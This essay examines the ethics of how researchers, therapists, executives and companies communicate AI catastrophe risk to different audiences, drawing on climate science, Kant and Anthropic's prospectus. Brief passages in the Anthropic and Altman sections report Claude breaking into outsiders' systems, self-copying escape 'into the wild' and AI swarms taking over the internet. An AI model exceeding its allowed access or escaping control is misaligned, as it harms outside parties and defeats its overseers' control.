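Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* describes stricter advice that Schneider gave at a Stanford seminar in 2001. He said a scientist who advocates should learn what her own values are by talking to colleagues who will criticise her. She should give explicit numbers, label her speculations, and not hype the danger, even though fear might get people to act. He contrasted this with "courtroom epistemology", in which nobody thinks it is her job to make her opponent's case. A researcher who followed his advice would say, "I put it at 40%, and that's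 my judgement, not a measurement." That is short enough for television, so the bind he described in 1989 is less severe than it sounded, at least when stating the odds.

### John's case against sincerity

John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent, and that it is dangerous to say they do. Many people picture science as tidier than it is, so seeing how scientists work may confuse them or put them off science.

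*Scientific deceit* (John 2018) argues that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which is making a claim because of the good that will follow if people believe it, even though it isn't well established. In the paper's example, an epidemiologist says a vaccine is safe so that parents will keep vaccinating their children, although her evidence doesn't establish its safety by her field's standards.

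On this view, a scientist's private beliefs don't matter. A creationist geologist speaks properly when he reports established findings about the deep past. A climate scientist may be convinced that warming is worse than people fear, but if her field requires review and nobody has reviewed her evidence, she should not announce her conviction as a scientist, even if she is right.

John's rule is awkward for the researcher because neither "This is solvable" nor her 40% is well established. If she says "This is solvable" as a scientist to recruit people, she speaks wishfully. She could report, as a scientist, that experts disagree widely and that no method is known to work, then say that what follows is her own opinion, and give it.

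In a reply to John, Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would not tell a patient that he had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. John's argument reminded Moore of those doctors, and he argues that experts often don't trust the public. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, objects that John permits scientists to lie to keep the public's trust. This seems a little unfair, since John's rule condemns the epidemiologist and allows scientists to assert a claim they disbelieve only when science has established that claim.

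Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that John's case looks weak once we consider journalism. One possible reason is that a reporter who phones a scientist often wants to know what she herself thinks of the evidence, so an insincere answer would be useless to him.

Scientists may still lose some trust by being honest. According to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness about good news raises trust, but openness about bad news lowers it. The paper proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that scientists needn't lie to seem reliable. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that people lose trust when they suspect someone is withholding information for their own good. Both could be right, because concealment protects trust only until people notice it.

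John's argument is strongest where scientists have already agreed on what they can say as a field, as climate scientists have on many questions. AI researchers have no such agreement on the odds of an AI catastrophe. Students who ask a researcher about those odds mostly want her own judgement, so her sincerity matters more.

### Hope in an official report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the nearest thing AI has to the big climate assessments. It summarises the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give no probability of losing control of AI. They write that some experts find this implausible, others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and some take human extinction seriously as a possible result.

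They conclude that the path of AI "is not fixed" and that people's choices will shape it, but they don't call the problem solvable. They describe current ways of managing the risks as improving but insufficient.

Yoshua Bengio, the chair, expresses his personal hope in a signed foreword. He writes that working with the other experts "has left me hopeful", and that they are making progress towards understanding the risks. Better understanding is a modest reason for hope, and he doesn't claim that catastrophe is unlikely. A disclaimer says the report doesn't necessarily represent his views. Speaking for himself in an interview at the launch, he said, "We can't be in total denial about those risks" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Readers can therefore distinguish the report's summary of the evidence from Bengio's own views. A lecturer could help her listeners do the same by telling them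 when she moves from reporting evidence to expressing hope.

In another foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes that international cooperation can bring "security, opportunity and growth" to every nation and citizen. This is much more hopeful than anything in Bengio and colleagues' conclusion, but few readers will mistake it for a finding, because they expect ministers to sound optimistic.

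### When listeners know they are hearing an advocate

Suppose researchers have tried ten safety methods. A student thinks the field is equally likely to be in good shape, with seven successes, or in bad shape, with three. A speaker then describes three methods that worked.

If the student thinks she picked the three at random, he should take them as good news. The chance of picking three successes is (7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8), or about 29%, if the field is in good shape, and (3 × 2 × 1) / (10 × 9 × 8), or about 0.8%, if it is in bad shape. Three successes are 35 times as likely if the field is in good shape, so his confidence that it is should rise from 50% to 97%. But if he knows that she would have described three successes either way, he has learned nothing about the field's condition and should stay at 50%.

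An organiser wearing her group's T-shirt therefore does little harm by describing only successes. But if a scientist comes to recruit under a poster that announces "the state of AI safety", the same three examples could move the whole audience to 97%.

People discount a speaker's claims too little even when they know about the speaker's interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, who earned more if the guess was too high. When the guessers knew about this incentive, the advisers inflated their suggestions further, from about $20 to about $24, and the guessers didn't correct for it enough. So telling an audience "I'm an advocate" doesn't entitle anyone to exaggerate.

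A company executive's bias is especially hard to correct for because it could run in either direction. An executive who tells senators that the problem is solvable may want to avoid regulation, while one who warns of catastrophe may want his product to sound powerful. Executives can help by saying what their companies would gain if senators believed them, and by giving reasons that people outside the company can check.

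Scientists may hide their advocacy because they fear for their reputations. Schneider warned that politicians assume a scientist who advocates is suppressing the evidence against her position. But *Advocacy defending science or destroying it* (Messling et al., 2025) notes that climate scientists now sign petitions and join protests. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy makes scientists less credible by showing each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only gave information and others urged action. People found him about equally credible in five cases, and less credible when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. The study used only one fictional scientist and showed each person only one statement, but it suggests that a researcher could open her talk with "I'm here partly to recruit you" and lose very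 little credibility.

### What a counsellor can leave out

A therapist can do a lot for a frightened student without making any claim about AI. She can ask how many hours he spends reading about it at night, whom he talks to, and what he has stopped doing since he became afraid. He needs to sleep whether the risk is 2% or 40%, so she doesn't have to decide which is right.

Research on climate distress suggests that a therapist can help a computer science student who is worried about AI without playing down the danger. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala distinguishes three ways young people cope with climate change: playing it down, trying to solve it, and looking for meaning, for example by trusting that many others are working on it too. Among the twelve-year-olds she studied, those who concentrated on solving the problem tended to feel worse, while those who found meaning tended to feel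 better. She also found that young people whose hope was based on denial tended to do less for the environment. These are correlations, and a twelve-year-old worrying about the climate differs from a student worrying about AI. Still, the findings give a therapist some reason to look for comfort that doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is.

The American Counseling Association's code of ethics lists veracity, or dealing truthfully with people, among the profession's basic principles. The American Psychological Association's code also calls for truthfulness. It allows some deception that does more good than harm, but requires psychologists to consider whether they need it and to repair any mistrust it causes. Its requirement that they work within the limits of their competence matters more here. A therapist who says "The experts have this under control" is giving a client who is inclined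 to trust her an opinion on a subject she hasn't studied. She makes much the same mistake if she treats his fear as a distorted belief, since some respected researchers share it.

Suppose someone asks his counsellor directly, "Are we all going to die?" She can ask what made him think of it today, but if he still wants an answer, she should give him one. She could say, "I don't know, and I'm the wrong person to estimate it. Researchers disagree. Many think it's unlikely, and some are very worried." If she privately puts the risk at 40%, she can decline to discuss her view, but she must not tell him she doesn't have one.

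Some anxious people ask for reassurance many times a day, and each answer calms them only briefly. A therapist and her client can agree beforehand that she will answer only the first time he asks. Her silence after that doesn't mislead him, because he knows the reason for it.

### Whether a role can permit a falsehood

A defence lawyer has about as much freedom to be one-sided as anyone. She generally needn't volunteer facts that would hurt her client, and the jury knows this. But the American Bar Association's model rules forbid her to knowingly make a false statement of fact to the court, or to tell the jury that she personally believes her client is innocent, which would add her own credibility to the case. A campaigner adds his own credibility in a similar way when he tells students, "I've been in this field for ten years, and I know we'll win."

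Actors say false things without asserting them, and the audience knows that. Stella asserts something she believes is false, but the evidence supports it. Neither justification applies to a counsellor who thinks catastrophe is likely and tells a client "It will be fine", because the client takes this as her opinion and no body of evidence supports it.

Kvanvig observes in *Norms of Assertion* that everyone in the debate accepts that norms of assertion can give way when a life is at stake. But that exception depends on the emergency, not the speaker's job, so a passer-by trying to talk a man off a bridge has as much claim to it as a therapist.

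Professional norms also change. When researchers repeated the 1961 survey of cancer doctors in 1979, 97% preferred to tell the patient the diagnosis. Doctors in 1961 could have correctly said that concealment was normal in their profession, but that would not have helped a patient who wanted to put his affairs in order.

### A researcher who mentors anxious students

The researcher supervises a doctoral student who has begun to have panic attacks about AI. She wants to comfort him, but he knows she is an expert and will hear "We'll be all right" as a forecast. She can't say, as the therapist can, that she is the wrong person to estimate the odds. She also needs him to finish an experiment, so, like an advocate, she has an interest in keeping him in the field.

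The American Psychological Association tells psychologists not to take on a second role with a client if it is likely to impair their judgement or harm the client. The reason for the rule also applies to the researcher, though she isn't a psychologist, because the student may hide how bad he feels from someone who will write his references. She can listen and lighten his workload, but she should help him find a counsellor rather than try to treat him herself.

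As his mentor, she has some freedom over timing. If he asks what she thinks, she could reply, "I'll tell you if you want to know. Would you like to hear it now, or tomorrow when you've slept?" He may guess that the answer isn't cheerful, but he can still choose whether and when to hear it. If he wants it now, she can say, "About 40%. That's my own judgement, and most researchers who answer surveys give much lower numbers. You don't have to decide anything today."

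A week later he asks whether he should leave AI safety. She can tell him what she thinks of his work, and then say, "I'd like you to stay, but I need you for this experiment, so talk to someone who doesn't." If she only tells him "You can help solve it", he can't tell whether she is giving her assessment as a scientist or trying to keep him because she is short of staff.

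## Saying different things to different audiences

The doctoral student now knows that his supervisor puts the risk at 40%. Suppose he reads in the university newspaper that she told first-years, "This is solvable, and you can help solve it," without giving a number. He may wonder whether she was honest with him or with them.

Leahy and Alfour are suspicious of anyone who stresses different beliefs to different listeners, but everybody talks differently to different people. The researcher also briefs government officials, and her briefing could differ from her lecture in several ways.

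| What differs | Officials | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | She talks about "loss of control" | She talks about AI that stops doing what people want |
| Emphasis | She spends most of the hour on licensing | She spends most of the hour on research careers |
| Implied probability | They leave thinking she puts the risk at 40% | They leave thinking she puts it at 5% |
| Asserted fact | "Nobody has a method that works on a superintelligence" | "We already have a method that works" |

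She can't believe both sentences about methods, so if she says them on the same day, she has lied to somebody. The two audiences also come away with incompatible ideas of her estimate, so she has misled the students even if everything she told them was true.

A researcher can honestly use different words and emphasis with different audiences, but the differences matter when they leave people with different ideas of the odds or the stakes. An official who hears about "safety incidents" may picture a data leak, while a student who hears that everyone could die pictures something much worse, even if the researcher had the same event in mind both times.

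A speaker may also have changed her mind. If she put the risk at 5% in 2022 and 40% in 2026, she could have been honest both times. The best evidence of dishonesty comes from conflicting statements made close together, or from what she said in between.

### Kant on plans that need secrecy

In an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim fails this test if announcing it would make everyone resist and so defeat the plan. Kant thought people could be counted on to resist like this only if the plan was unjust to them.

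One of his examples is a ruler who promises to help another state and later wants to get out of it. The ruler claims that he made the promise as sovereign, but that as his country's highest official he must put its safety first. If he had announced beforehand that he treats promises this way, no other state would have dealt with him. A researcher would be using a similar trick if she gave officials one estimate "as a scientist" and students another "as a mentor", when she has only one estimate. (Sidgwick, who thought an act could be right only if it stayed secret, would not accept Kant's principle.)

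Kant's principle applies to policies, so it allows some secrets. The police can announce that they use unmarked cars without saying where the cars are. Likewise, the researcher can leave a student's panic attacks out of her briefing, because everyone would accept a policy of keeping such things private.

One practical check is to imagine her audiences exchanging transcripts, and ask whether either would have to revise its view of what she believes about something it was relying on. Whether they would feel deceived is a rougher guide, since a student might simply be hurt that the officials got a longer talk. She could also try explaining the difference to the students. They would probably accept "I told them more about licensing because they write the laws," but they wouldn't accept "I left out the number because you might not have applied."

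### Altman in 2015 and 2023

On 25 February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted that sentence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was.

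Altman answered by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't named it. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

Altman doesn't seem to have stopped believing over those eight years that AI might kill everyone. In January 2023 he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Six days after the hearing, he and two colleagues wrote publicly about the possibility of existential risk, and on 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

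Altman may have thought extinction less likely in 2023 than in 2015, and nothing he told Blumenthal was false. He also told another senator, John Kennedy, that regulators should test whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". But when Blumenthal asked about his worst fear and suggested a much milder reading of Altman's own words, Altman didn't correct him. That was evasive, and someone who relied on the exchange would have had to revise their idea of Altman's views after reading the statement of 30 May.

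Blumenthal effectively had the earlier transcript, yet he still took "the continued existence of humanity" to be about jobs. So publishing everything a speaker says doesn't ensure that people understand it, and a speaker who notices a misunderstanding should correct it.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. Its leaders had spent much of the year writing for the public about the dangers of AI. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believed "deeply in our ability to prevail" but that people must face the situation "squarely and without illusions". In September, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

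Anthropic told investors about the possibility of extinction too. It warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also said there was "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing such risks (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Its filing gave 93 of 335 pages to risks of all kinds, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which had listed in June.

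The odds are less clear. Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10–25%. (Nolan describes this as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but when Amodei gave the range on a podcast in 2023, he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which people might survive.) "Could pose" would be true whether the chance was 25% or one in a million. Companies that go public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have good reason to include remote ones, because shareholders may sue over a risk they left out. An experienced investor may therefore read "could pose existential risks" as a lawyer's precaution and guess that the company's leaders put the chance far below 10%.

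Critics disagreed about how strong the warning was. The Los Angeles Times' columnist found the company's effort to warn investors remarkable, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both have a point, since the company wrote a great deal about risk but little about how likely the worst outcome is. In January, Amodei had warned that AI could make so much money that leaders would be tempted to play down its risks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

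Much of the difference is only in vocabulary and emphasis. Investors are buying part of a business, so Anthropic told them that AI might outrun its safety measures and "adversely affect our business". It also told them about its vision to "bring forth an age of miracles", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). It left out some details that it had given the public. In September it had said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week. The draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An investor who looked up the 6% might be disappointed, but probably wouldn't feel deceived.

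It's also unclear how many investors base their decisions on the odds of extinction. If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will be worth the same, as Mowshowitz points out, so an investor who cares only about returns can ignore that outcome when choosing between them. Others might refuse to fund the company if they knew its chief executive's estimate went as high as 25%. By the fourth day of the company's presentations, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as it was selling, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. They may have accepted the risk or ignored it.

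Anthropic's statements about whether it is slowing down may conflict more seriously. On 19 November, the company's first day of trading, Amodei told CNBC that it could drive at 200 miles an hour but had essentially said, "Maybe let's only drive at 90" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). A viewer could easily conclude that Anthropic has already slowed down. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it won't slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

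Amodei could perhaps reconcile the two statements, since he may have been describing what he wants the whole industry to do. In his comparison, people had previously been driving at 60, so 90 would still be faster than before. But a viewer and an investor who compared transcripts would want to ask him how fast Anthropic is moving now.

After Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". But its prospectus warned investors about "misaligned behavior", which could include gaining access to other people's systems. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode includes the letter in a list of the company's inconsistencies that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company can believe that some past break-ins had an innocent explanation and that future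 ones might not. Anthropic also later walked the letter back, which looks more like a change of mind than an attempt to tell Congress and investors different things.

Outsiders can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### Officials, peers and the public

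Some campaigners accuse Anthropic of speaking more plainly in public than in government offices. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets officials. Samin gives no transcript and tells Anthropic's employees to ask for themselves. Amodei told the Senate in written testimony in July 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. But that was for a public hearing, so it doesn't show what the company's staff say in private meetings. Outsiders can't judge the accusation unless someone releases notes from those meetings.

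Geoffrey Hinton's case is better documented. In June 2024, at a Q&A at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said he personally thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that 10–20% was plausible once he took their opinions into account. He put the risk at 10–20% on BBC radio that December and again on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025.

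A radio listener who read the METR transcript might feel misled, but Hinton has a respectable reason for giving the lower number. If equally informed people disagree with him, he may be wrong, and 10–20% could be what he believes after allowing for that possibility. He was also willing to explain his method to people who could publish it.

Even so, listeners lose information if they hear only the adjusted figure. Suppose ten experts each privately think the evidence shows a 50% risk, but adjust towards 15% because they hear the others say it. The public will then think that ten people independently arrived at about 15%. Hinton could avoid this by giving both numbers, which could also help a student choosing between AI safety and plumbing. He could say, "My own reading of the evidence is over 50%, but people I respect think it's lower, so I'd settle on 10 to 20%."

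### Anderson's charge against climate scientists

The closest precedent comes from climate science. In *Duality in climate science*, an October 2015 commentary in *Nature Geoscience*, Kevin Anderson of the University of Manchester accused his colleagues of censoring their own research. He thought that their findings required revolutionary changes in how people live, and that scientists who accepted this were "reluctant to voice such thoughts openly".

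His main evidence was a set of 400 scenarios, collected for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that gave at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. In 344 of them, people later removed huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technology that nobody had used at that scale. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, although by 2015 it was clear that they had kept rising. Most politicians who read that 2°C was still within reach did not know about these assumptions.

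The usual defence is that a scenario describes what it would take to stay below 2°C and isn't a forecast. Modellers publish their assumptions and let governments decide. In 2016, Anderson and Glen Peters wrote in *Science* that relying on carbon removal was an unjust gamble. Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied that dismissing the technology would discard an option the world might need. In 2017, Detlef van Vuuren and other scenario builders conceded part of Anderson's point when they wrote that an open discussion of carbon removal was urgently needed.

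There is some evidence that scientists were more pessimistic than the official language. In 2009 *The Guardian* polled people who had attended a climate conference in Copenhagen. Nearly nine in ten respondents didn't expect governments to keep warming to 2°C, although about 60% thought it was still technically and economically possible. They shared these views with a newspaper, so they weren't keeping them secret.

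A scientist who told a minister "2°C is achievable" and told a friend "we won't achieve it" could have believed both. But if the minister took "achievable" to mean the odds were decent, reading her messages to the friend would have changed his mind about what she thought. The researcher's word "solvable" can be misread in the same way. Anderson's colleagues could at least point to published assumptions, but first-years can't look up what their lecturer thinks.

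### When comparing transcripts doesn't help

Comparing what a speaker tells different audiences won't expose one who misleads them all equally. If an executive privately puts the risk at 40% but tells students, senators and shareholders that it is 1%, his statements to them will match. Kant saw a similar limit to his publicity principle, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. Consistency therefore doesn't prove that a speaker is honest, so it still helps to know what he believes.

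Private remarks are an unreliable guide to what people believe. Coxon wrote that AI executives express fear in private, but someone who says "we're all going to die" late at night after a bad week might put the chance at 5% when calm. People also adjust what they say to fit in, so an optimist in a gloomy office may exaggerate his fears. A private remark is better evidence if the person has repeated it when calm or has acted on it.

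Different audiences also need different information. A minister deciding whether to license AI companies needs to know how a system might escape control, what the bill would prevent and how sure the experts are. A frightened fifteen-year-old who asks whether to bother revising for her exams needs to hear that experts disagree, that no one expects her to fix this, and that she should revise. If the same person advised both, the two conversations would have little in common, and the girl might be upset to read a transcript of the minister's. But that person would have deceived her only if they had let her think they weren't worried.

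A briefing may also contain things nobody should publish, such as a flaw that would let criminals break into a company's models. The researcher can tell her students that she is leaving out some security details. But this doesn't justify leaving out her 40% figure, because sharing it wouldn't help criminals.

### The lecture and the briefing

Suppose a researcher tells officials, "I put the chance of catastrophe at about 40%, and nobody has a method that we know will work." Later that day she tells students, "This is solvable, and you can help solve it." The two audiences then exchange transcripts.

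The students who had guessed 5% would have to revise their view of what she believes, so she has failed the check with them. The officials might also wonder whether she exaggerated the danger to get a law passed, or whether "solvable" means that researchers have the problem under control and no law is needed.

She can give the officials and the students different talks. She could tell both audiences that she puts the risk at about 40%, higher than most surveyed researchers do, and that nobody has solved the problem yet but she thinks people can. She could then spend fifty minutes asking the officials to license the largest models, or telling the students about research they might do. If either audience read the transcript of the other talk, they would learn nothing surprising about her.

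She may talk more loosely with colleagues over dinner, since they already know her estimate. But it would be a bad sign if she hoped no student could overhear. If her estimate falls to 30% between the briefing and the lecture, she should give the students the new figure and send the officials a correction.
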